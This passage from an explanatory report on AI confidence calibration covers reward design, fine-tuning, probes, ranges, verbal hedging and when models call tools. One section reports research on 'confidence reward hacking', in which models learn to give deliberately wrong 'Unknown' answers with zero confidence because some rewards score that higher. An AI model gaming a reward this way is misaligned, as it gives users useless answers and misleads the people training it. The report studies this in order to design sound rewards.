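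### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

RLCR needs its first term because the squared gap alone rewards accurate confidence but not correct answers. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and the reward is just −(c − z)². If the model states a confidence of 60%, it earns −0.16 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, or −0.24 on average. If it instead writes an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of zero, it earns 0, so this reward favors a model that is perfectly calibrated but useless.

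Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They work out which rewards encourage it, then train models with rewards that do and rewards that don't. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, on the easy questions from a hard mathematics set (DeepMath-103K) and the hard questions from a HotpotQA set with paragraphs removed. The column for deliberate errors gives a threshold. When the model's chance of being right is below it, a deliberate error earns more reward than an honest attempt.

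| Reward | If right | If wrong | Deliberate error pays below | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | never | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Squared gap only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 50% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | about 65% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
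| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | never | 51.1% | 20.3% |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | never | 33.1% | 19.2% |

In practice, some of the models did end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, and others did so selectively. With the doubled squared gap, accuracy on the HotpotQA set fell by about 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, relative to training on correctness alone. This is the pattern to expect if a model gives up on questions where its chance of being right is below a threshold, and it would be hard to notice in an overall accuracy figure.

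Models do not always learn the trick when the reward favors it. On a third set, BigMath, the doubled squared gap left accuracy on hard questions almost unchanged, at 31.9% against 32.3%, even though most of those questions should have been below the 50% threshold. Tan and colleagues do not establish when the trick appears. Some models may not learn it because reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model has already tried, and they may seldom try giving up.

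The logarithmic score causes trouble because its penalty grows without limit as stated confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, so no fixed bonus for correctness can make up for it. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size made it safe for any answer with more than a 1-in-203 chance of being right, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule. They prove that, apart from fixed bonuses, every safe reward is an average of that rule over many thresholds. Training on RLCR is therefore in effect training for users with many different thresholds at once. Its reward equals the average under the penalty rule when the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above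 t. At a confidence of 60%, the model answers in 84% of draws, so a right answer earns 0.84 on average. RLCR gives the same reward, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A wrong answer loses 0.36 on average in both.

Safe rewards can still push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Under RLCR, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.04 in expected reward by stating either 80% or 40%. Under the Brier-log hybrid, it loses about 0.077 by stating 80% but only 0.038 by stating 40%, so a model that can't state the exact value does better to err low. Tan and colleagues also constructed rewards that favour overconfidence. The models' confidence levels mostly followed the predicted order, with training on correctness alone producing the most overconfidence. The one exception was a run of Qwen3-4B, which often wrote its answers in an invalid format.

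Some underconfidence may be useful for tax figures, where a needless warning takes the user a few minutes and a missing one can do much more harm. However, the model trained with the hybrid reward answered only 33.1% of the easy mathematics questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on correctness alone. The hybrid reward never favours a deliberate error, so this result suggests that a reward can be hard to learn from even when its optimum is right.

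### Percentages that a model never tries

Even with a sound reward, a model can learn only from the percentages it states. Wang and colleagues' training run lowered ECE without raising AUROC, and they traced that result to the confidence values that models start with. They sampled ten responses to each question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

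In their analysis, the push that training gives to a particular percentage is

π × (u − J)

where π is how often the model states that percentage, u is the expected score for stating it, and J is the model's average score. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of problem, but states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other one. Stating 30% would score about 0.42 better. But because the model so seldom does it, the push is only about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, some 25 times stronger.

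After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model still used a few high confidence values and had mainly learned to shift between them. This brings average confidence closer to average accuracy, which lowers ECE, but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The trained model was 39.1 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. If its confidence was about right on Math500, it was nearly 30 points too high on MinervaMath.

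Their fix, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and software marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence target for an answer is halfway between its mark and the model's success rate on that question. If the model got a question right 30 times out of 50, its success rate is 0.6, so the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the targets match how hard the question is for the model while also separating right answers from wrong ones. The labels for GPT-3 matched the difficulty but did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

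About 61% of the targets were 0 or 1, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Wang and colleagues therefore chose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model would practise stating the values in between. They also trained the model to reproduce the reasoning behind right answers only, and used wrong answers just to teach it to state low confidence.

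They tested CalibSFT with RLCR and four other methods of reinforcement learning, on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight unfamiliar ones that mostly tested general knowledge and reading. It improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods on both groups, and average accuracy rose slightly. The figures for RLCR are typical:

| Measure | Mathematics, RLCR | Mathematics, with CalibSFT | Unfamiliar tasks, RLCR | Unfamiliar tasks, with CalibSFT |
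|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.3% | 67.2% | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

On the unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT improved calibration much more than discrimination. The percentages matched actual accuracy more closely on average, but they were only slightly more useful for deciding which answers to check. Fine-tuning also needed to be followed by reinforcement learning, without which AUROC on these tasks fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

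Damani and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. This gave their best calibration in the mathematics experiments, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget other things. CalibSFT avoided this loss, perhaps because it used the model's own responses, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

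Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may well start with a better internal signal, but may also be better at finding tricks like the deliberate error. These results are therefore a better guide to which rewards are sound than to how well calibrated a leading commercial model could become.

### Getting a percentage without asking for one

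A developer can also estimate a model's confidence without having the model state it. The method that needs the least computation is to read off the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For a number, this probability can be misleadingly low, because the model can write the same loan payment as "1,798.65", "$1798.65" or "about 1,800", and the probability is divided among them. It can be misleadingly high when the model reasons before answering, because the model has usually settled on an answer in its working, and the final answer then gets a high probability even if the working was wrong.

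Another way is to fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. A third is to train a second model, a classifier, to read and judge each answer. Damani and colleagues compared all of these after training on mathematics problems. The classifier row shows results for the better of their two classifiers.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
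|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, trained on correctness only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Probe | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Stated, fine-tuning then RLCR | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On familiar mathematics, the classifier was clearly better than plain RLCR at spotting errors, but it required training and running a second model of the same size. On unfamiliar tasks it fell slightly behind, so much of its advantage was specific to the training problems. A company that wanted warnings only on, say, mortgage calculations could reasonably choose a classifier, but stated confidence looks better for a general assistant.

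The probe did worst of the three trained approaches, but internal signals may be more useful than this result suggests. Damani and colleagues read only the model's last layer. Guo and colleagues fitted a probe to predict errors in the model that marks its own doubts, and found the strongest signal in the middle layers. A probe also adds no text to the reply, whereas RLCR's full analysis averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness. The model's reward does not depend on the probe, so using one gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, which for most commercial models means the developer.

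Consistency between repeated answers is another signal of whether a model is right, and checking it requires no access to the model's internals. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. This check reduced errors but also accuracy, so ranking models by accuracy would discourage developers from using it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the models scored higher with the check than without it at every penalty tested.

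Stated confidence also seems to carry information that agreement among a model's answers does not. When Damani and colleagues took several answers from an RLCR model and chose among them by vote, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than counting votes equally.

A developer could go further and reward agreement among a model's answers to the same question, which would need no answer key. This matters for forecasts and engineering estimates, where a key may not exist for years. But a model can be consistently wrong, as Gemini often was in the second ORCA round. Rewarding agreement directly would make this worse, because a model can get the full reward by settling on one answer to each question, right or wrong. Rewarding the model for stating how often its answers agree would be safer, but a model that always makes the same carrying mistake would then learn to state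 high confidence in the result.

There is little reason to accept that risk when an answer key exists, as it does for almost all arithmetic. CalibSFT also relies on repeated answers, but it generates them during training and checks them against the key, so the user waits for only one answer.

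## Should doubt be given as a range, a percentage or words?

A percentage chance of being right suits a loan payment, which is either right or wrong, better than it suits an estimate. If a 375,000 dollar house gains 3.5% a year, it will be worth 528,974.54 dollars in ten years, but the chance that it sells for exactly that price is close to zero. "I'm 70% sure it will be worth about 529,000 dollars" doesn't help much either, because the user can't tell whether a sale at 500,000 would count as right.

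A range with a percentage attached avoids this problem. If a model gives 90% ranges for the prices of many houses, about nine in ten should contain the actual price, and the share that do is called coverage.

### How often do models' ranges contain the true value?

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested the ranges models give using FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, and a model had to give a range between two powers of ten at a stated level of confidence. The main test put 500 questions to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

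Ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly widened the ranges. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% when they asked for 95% and 64% when they asked for 99%.

These models were small and are now old, and the prompt limited each reply to 256 tokens, which left little room to work through a calculation. Some of the misses may also come from errors in the answer key. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so a single layer takes roughly 3 × 10^14 pennies. The key gives 10^13, so a model that gave the sensible range of 10^14 to 10^15 would have counted as wrong. The paper prints only four questions, including this one, which is too few to show how common such errors are.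 The 65% is good evidence that these models' ranges were too narrow, but it is a poor guide to how current assistants would do.

GPT-4o mini's token probabilities showed more doubt than the ranges it wrote. Epstein and colleagues asked it for only the power of ten, then built a range from the answers to which it gave the highest probabilities. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three targets. That is still too low for the 95% and 99% targets, but the improvement fits the earlier evidence that models have information about their accuracy that their answers leave out.

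### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is easy to game, since a range from zero to ten billion dollars will contain the price of almost any house. The Winkler interval score also charges for width. For a range from L to U with confidence 1 − α, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range)

The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range, and a lower score is better.

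Suppose a model gives 457,000 to 611,000 dollars as its 90% range for the house. Here α is 0.1, so 2/α is 20. If the house sells for 550,000, the score is the width of the range, 154,000. If it sells for 430,000, the range misses by 27,000 and the score is 154,000 + 20 × 27,000 = 694,000. A wider range of 400,000 to 700,000 scores 300,000 at either price. If 430,000 and 550,000 were the only possible prices, the narrower range would have the better expected score as long as the chance of the lower price was below about 27%.

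Epstein and colleagues prove that a model gets its best expected Winkler score by giving honest ranges. For a 90% range, it should put the lower end where it estimates a 5% chance of a lower value, and the upper end where it estimates a 5% chance of a higher one. The Winkler score is therefore a proper scoring rule, and a developer could use it as a reward, much as RLCR uses the squared gap for stated confidence. Unlike the squared gap, it needs no extra term to discourage deliberate errors, because only a narrow range in the right place scores well. The developer would need to measure errors as proportions, or as powers of ten as FermiEval does, because otherwise the most expensive houses would dominate the training.

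### Widening ranges to fit past errors

A developer can also correct the ranges without retraining the model. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction, which works in three steps:

1. Collect past ranges for which the true value is now known, and record how far each true value fell outside its range. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearest end as a negative number.
2. Sort these misses from smallest to largest. With n past ranges and a target of 1 − α, take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
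3. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount.

With 99 past house forecasts and a target of 90%, each end of a new range moves outward by the 90th smallest miss. If that miss is $35,000, a range of $457,000 to $611,000 becomes $422,000 to $646,000.

The adjusted range then has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, however bad the model's original ranges were. The guarantee holds only if the past and future questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that the new question could just as well have been one of the old ones. Forecasts collected while prices were rising do not meet this condition if the market then crashes. The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions, so coverage could be 97% for suburban houses and 70% for city flats. A ten-year forecast can't be checked for ten years, so the method is more practical for something like repair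 costs, where the bill comes within weeks.

On FermiEval, the adjustment brought all three models close to their targets. At 99%, it cut the average Winkler score from 293 to 119, which is a large improvement but still very poor. Each power of ten in width adds one point, so a range from a thousand to a million would score 3 if it held the true value. With coverage near 99%, a score of 119 means that the adjusted ranges were dozens of powers of ten wide, or that the few misses were out by dozens of powers of ten, or some of both. The 99% adjustment depends on the worst errors. With 500 past questions, it equals the fifth-largest miss, so a few wild answers widen the range for every question. A 90% range is much less sensitive to them, and probably more useful to someone planning a budget.

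### Why were the ranges too narrow?

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain why coverage stayed flat. They suppose that a model has inferred a sound distribution of possible values but uses only a slice of it for each answer. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random between answers. When the model gives a 99% range, the range covers 99% of the slice, so its actual coverage is 0.99 × β. If β is 0.65, ranges at 90%, 95% and 99% will contain the true value about 59%, 62% and 64% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o mini's 63%, 59% and 64%.

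Epstein and colleagues state this hypothesis as an assumption. They devised it to explain the flat coverage, so the flat coverage isn't independent evidence for it. Alternatively, models may simply have learned what ranges usually look like and write ones of similar width whatever percentage the user requests.

Asking a model the same question many times could help decide between the two explanations. If the tunnel exists, the model's ranges should move around from one answer to the next. Epstein and colleagues prove that pooling the ranges would then fix the problem. A pooled 90% range would run from the 5th percentile of the lower ends to the 95th percentile of the upper ends. If the model is just writing ranges of a habitual width in the same place, pooling will change little. Epstein and colleagues report no experiment with this remedy, which would also require many answers to each question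 and so more computation.

### Several answers with a probability each

When a doubtful number has only a few plausible values, a short list with a probability for each is better than a range, which would mostly contain numbers that nobody thinks are right. For example, this year's standard deduction might be the figure the model remembers or a newer one, and a retirement total can depend on whether deposits earn interest from the month or the year the saver makes them.

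In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to produce such lists by extending the RLCR reward from one answer to several. The reward adds a point for each right answer in the list and subtracts the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. When a question has only one right answer, the probabilities must total no more than 100%, so the list works as a small probability distribution.

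In medical diagnosis, where several conditions could fit a patient's symptoms, the model's lists of three contained 0.77 right answers on average. A model trained with ordinary RLCR averaged 0.65 when it answered three separate times, and used 1,378 tokens instead of 510. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the model trained to give a single answer. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the first answer was right 19% of the time, against 17% for the single-answer model. Training a model to give lists may therefore hurt users who read only the first item, at least on some tasks.

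Puri and colleagues tested diagnosis, factual questions and code, so their results are only indirect evidence about numbers. Their reward also gives no credit for close answers. That could suit exact figures such as a tax threshold, but a model that predicted a house price one dollar too high would earn nothing. An interval score would be a better basis for training on estimates like that.

A model may also be unable to settle on a single probability. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* that the usual ways of asking for one fail systematically when, for example, the question is ambiguous. They instead prompt models for imprecise probabilities, which can be ranges such as 50% to 80%. If the user's question is ambiguous, though, it is usually simpler to ask what they meant.

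### What does "likely" mean?

People mostly express doubt in words, which are vaguer than percentages. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how GPT-4 and 123 people interpreted 17 phrases such as "likely". GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the phrases, and the median readings of "likely" were 15 percentage points apart. Kejriwal's article about the study, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), illustrates a gap of that size with a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance and a human reader who assumes about 65%.

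Newer models interpret probability words more like people do than GPT-4 did. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to read the others as somewhat more probable than people did, by an average of around 5 points for "likely" and "unlikely". The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. People also disagree with each other about "possible", which some take to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

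If a model writes that an error in a tax figure is "unlikely", the user will tend to infer a lower chance of error than the model assigns to that word. If it writes that the figure is "likely" right, the user will tend to infer a lower chance that it is right, and may check it unnecessarily. "Likely right" is therefore the safer wording, although the gap of about 5 points between the two readings is small compared with the overconfidence of many models. Petridis and colleagues also tested each word by itself, and a model could use the same word differently in an answer.

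In another test, researchers gave a model a percentage, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what percentage that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's final percentage was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points, and Mistral 7B was off by 27, more than if it had answered 50% every time. So a large model can turn a percentage into words without losing much information, but some small ones lose nearly all of it.

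### Do models hedge in the right places?

Even if a model and a user agree on what "probably" means, the word is useless if the model attaches it to right and wrong answers alike. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* by training a small program on people's ratings to turn hedged sentences into confidence scores. The table gives some of their AUROC figures for SimpleQA's factual questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

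| Model | Own choice of words | Words, when told to hedge if unsure | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Telling the models to hedge helped all four, though GPT-5 only slightly. With that instruction, words separated right answers from wrong ones better than percentages did for the two Claude models, while percentages did better for the two OpenAI models. This is a reason to test both formats on each model instead of assuming that percentages are more informative because they look more exact.

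Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being told to. For each of 200 questions, they measured how closely ten of the model's answers agreed, and used that to set how confident the training sentences sounded. On another set of factual questions, NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and calibration stayed very poor, with an ECE of 0.76.

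The raters often disagreed about how confident a sentence sounded. Five people rated each of 10,000 sentences, but only 1,622 sentences had at least three ratings close to the typical value for their level of confidence. Some of this disagreement came from careless rating. But Tao and colleagues accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean either 30% or 70%, and a single average can't represent both interpretations.

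### False precision

The number of digits in an estimate also signals confidence. Giving the future house price as 528,974.54 dollars suggests that the estimate is accurate to the cent. But if growth were 3.6% a year instead of 3.5%, the price would be about 5,100 dollars higher, and nobody knows the growth rate that precisely, so every digit after the first two is noise. "Around 530,000 dollars" would reflect the uncertainty better, and "460,000 to 610,000 dollars" would be better still, because readers could take 530,000 to be accurate to the nearest ten thousand.

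An imprecise number should be given with fewer digits or as a range, but an exact number that may contain a mistake needs to be checked instead. For example, a loan payment of 1,798.65 dollars should keep its cents because the loan amount, rate and term determine it exactly. If the model makes a carrying mistake and gets 1,788.65, writing "about 1,790" makes the answer sound cautious but leaves it wrong.

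Percentages can be falsely precise too. The RLCR model's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average on unfamiliar tasks, so the difference between "83% sure" and "80% sure" is meaningless to a user.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, has a section on expressing uncertainty. The details here come from the October 2025 version. Some of the wording may have changed since then, because OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning.

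The October 2025 version favours words. A model should say "I think" or "It might be", and should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. When it is unsure of a number, it should use round figures and terms like "about", and can give a range where appropriate. In one example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, and the model may answer "Over 100" or "100-150" but not "127".

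A range like "100-150" is helpful without a percentage, but the reader can't tell whether it should contain the true value half the time or nearly always. Nobody can measure its calibration either, because that requires a stated percentage to compare with how often such ranges contain the true value. This hardly matters for casual questions, but someone deciding how much to borrow could reasonably ask for the percentage, and a bank that builds on OpenAI's models could instruct the models to give it every time.

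OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. This discourages both bluffing and needless hedging. But the ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, not how much better each is than the next, so it can't determine how unsure a model should be before it hedges or declines. Kalai and colleagues' rule does determine when to decline, because it sets a specific penalty for each error. OpenAI's section also doesn't specify how often an answer that begins with "I think" should be right.

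The more specific advice is that a model should warn users whenever its doubt would or should change what they do, and more readily when a mistake could cost money or cause injury. The suggested phrases include "If my calculations are correct" and "If my information is up to date", which at least show the user whether the possible error is in the arithmetic or in outdated information, such as an old mortgage rate. A model that doesn't know a hash, a long code that software computes from a piece of text, should say so and recommend a dedicated program. Putting "I believe" in front of a wrong code does not make the answer acceptable. This advice is sensible because a hash, account number or tax reference with one wrong digit is useless.

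These rules describe a target. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

### A loan answer with a specific warning

Suppose a user asks in December 2026 what a 300,000 dollar loan over 30 years would cost at today's average rate, and what a 375,000 dollar house might be worth in ten years. The model uses a calculator, but takes the mortgage rate from memory. A typical answer might be:

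> At today's average rate of 6.19%, your payment will be $1,835.46 a month. In ten years your house will be worth $528,974.54. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

The arithmetic is correct, and the disclaimer is true. But the rate is a year old, the house price has far too many digits, and the user has no idea which number to check. A better answer names the doubtful figure, gives the reason for the doubt and explains how to check it:

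> At 6.19%, your payment would be $1,835.46 a month. I used a calculator, but the rate is the US average I remember from December 2025, and I haven't looked up the current one. Each extra percentage point would add roughly $200 a month. You can ask your lender for today's rate and enter it in a mortgage calculator for a 30-year, $300,000 loan. The house could be worth about $460,000 to $610,000 in ten years if its price grows by 2% to 5% a year. Growth could also fall outside that range, so I wouldn't rely on the higher figure when deciding how much to borrow.

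## When should a model hand a calculation to a tool?

If a model is likely to get a sum wrong and has a calculator, using it is better than giving a doubtful answer with a warning. But each call takes time and may cost money, and some calls make the answer worse. A model should call a tool when the expected gain in accuracy, weighted by the stakes, is greater than the cost:

(p_tool − p_alone) × S > C

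Here p_tool and p_alone are the chances of a right answer with and without the tool, S is the harm a wrong answer would do to the user, and C is the extra money and time the call takes. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives essentially the same rule.

An 18% tip on a $64.50 restaurant bill is $11.61. Suppose the model gets such calculations right 99% of the time on its own and 99.9% of the time with a calculator, and a mistake costs the diner $1. Using the calculator then saves the diner an average of 0.009 × $1, or 0.9 cents. If the call takes two seconds and the diner values time at $20 an hour, the delay alone costs 1.1 cents, so the model should answer without the calculator.

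A pension projection, by contrast, justifies calling a calculator. ORCA's example is a 35-year-old who has $40,000, saves $500 a month until 67 and earns 7% a year. Suppose the model gets the total right 80% of the time alone and 98% with a calculator, and a wrong total leads to decisions that cost the saver $1,000. The expected gain from the calculator is 0.18 × $1,000 = $180, while the delay again costs about a cent. The calculator would be worth calling even if it raised the chance of a right answer by only one in 50,000, because the expected gain would still be two cents.

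Rough estimates of the stakes and the delay are enough. The two probabilities are harder to estimate, because the model has to predict how often it would be right alone and how well it would use the tool.

### What models do when they can choose

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and six open models on each question without a tool, then with a tool they had to use, and then with a tool they could choose to use. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the tool helped on each question, and the third shows whether the model used it on the right questions.

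The paper divides the decision into need, utility and affordability. A model has a true need for a tool if it can't answer adequately without one, which for arithmetic means that its unaided answer is wrong. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it. It can't be positive where there is no need, because a tool can't improve a right answer. Affordability is whether the gain is worth making the call. If the model can make only ten calls, the best policy is to use them on the ten questions with the largest gains.

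Three of the tasks came with a calculator that was free to use. These tasks were 1,319 school-style word problems with the original small numbers replaced by large ones, 1,000 products of several numbers with up to four digits each, and 1,000 squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. The table shows accuracy for three of the seven models and how often each called the calculator when it had a choice.

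| Model | Task | No calculator | Forced to use it | Free choice | Calls under free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Word problems | 72% | 75% | 73% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | Products | 99% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | Squares | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Word problems | 52% | 28% | 51% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Products | 31% | 29% | 29% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Squares | 0% | 66% | 35% | 56% |
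| Llama 3.2 3B | Word problems | 18% | 2% | 2% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Products | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Squares | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 used the calculator for 66% of the products, although it got only about 1% wrong without it. It used the calculator for 29% of the word problems, although this would have corrected its answer on only about 4%, and it still didn't use it for many of those. Mistral Small could have corrected 656 squares with the calculator. It didn't use the calculator for 305 of them, and used it for 204 other squares where it didn't help.

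Needless calls did not hurt GPT-5.5's results on the products. On the word problems, though, all six open models did worse when they had to use the calculator. Requiring it corrected 10 of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong. This model also called the calculator for all 1,000 squares and got none right. The calculator could square any of those numbers, so the model must have written bad requests or misused the results. Wu and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, which may have understated how much tools can help models that need longer replies.

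Models were also bad at keeping to a budget. In a related test with web search, most of the open models made fewer calls when the stated price rose, but still overspent. A developer who needs a spending limit should enforce it in software.

A tool can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions. The models got 98.2% right without a tool and 63.5% right with a related tool that could not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected, so the problem is specific to certain models, and newer ones may not have it. Adding one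 sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%.

### A signal that models do not act on

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests how models decide whether to call a tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own tasks and tools, and 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. The environments fall into three groups, based on the question a model must answer before it decides.

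| Question | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 235 × 48 | Arithmetic with numbers in the trillions |
| Do I know this? | The capital of France | A fact about an invented place |
| Can I carry out these steps reliably? | The output of a one-line program | The output of a program that loops 20 times |

A loan payment raises the first question, today's mortgage rate the second, and a repayment schedule with 360 rows the third.

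Sun and colleagues tested six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. By default, the models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls, including on tasks that needed them. Average accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. For each call avoided, accuracy fell nearly three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

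Asking models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool worked a little better for some Qwen models. But it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described calling a tool but never produced a valid call.

The models' internal activity contained better information about when they needed a tool than their behavior suggested. Sun and colleagues had each model answer 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the answer was wrong. They then recorded the model's internal activity after it read each task but before it wrote anything, and fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from that activity. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

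To act on this signal, software begins the model's reply with a sentence saying that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The effect on accuracy differed widely between models, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 9.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B gaining 5.2.

The probe was also a better guide than the models' own statements. In a comparison on Qwen3-4B, the researchers used different signals to choose the opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's own answer about whether it could solve the task alone. When the model instead stated its confidence as a percentage, it behaved much like Model B with its constant 70%, giving the same figure so often that three different cut-offs produced identical results.

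*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a stricter definition of need. Four small models answered 4,000 arithmetic questions ten times each without a calculator, and a model counted as needing one for a question if it was wrong even once. The models' decisions about whether to call the calculator did not match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of questions. Qwen3-8B mostly called it when it had no need to, while Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to call it when it did need to.

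In the two models that Cheng and colleagues traced in detail, most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one occurred on questions where a probe had correctly detected whether the model needed the tool. Just before the model began its reply, the internal direction for needing a tool was almost at right angles to the direction for calling one. The earlier work on internal and stated confidence found the same near-right angle. Using the probe to force or block calls cut mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B.

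### What the probes imply for warnings

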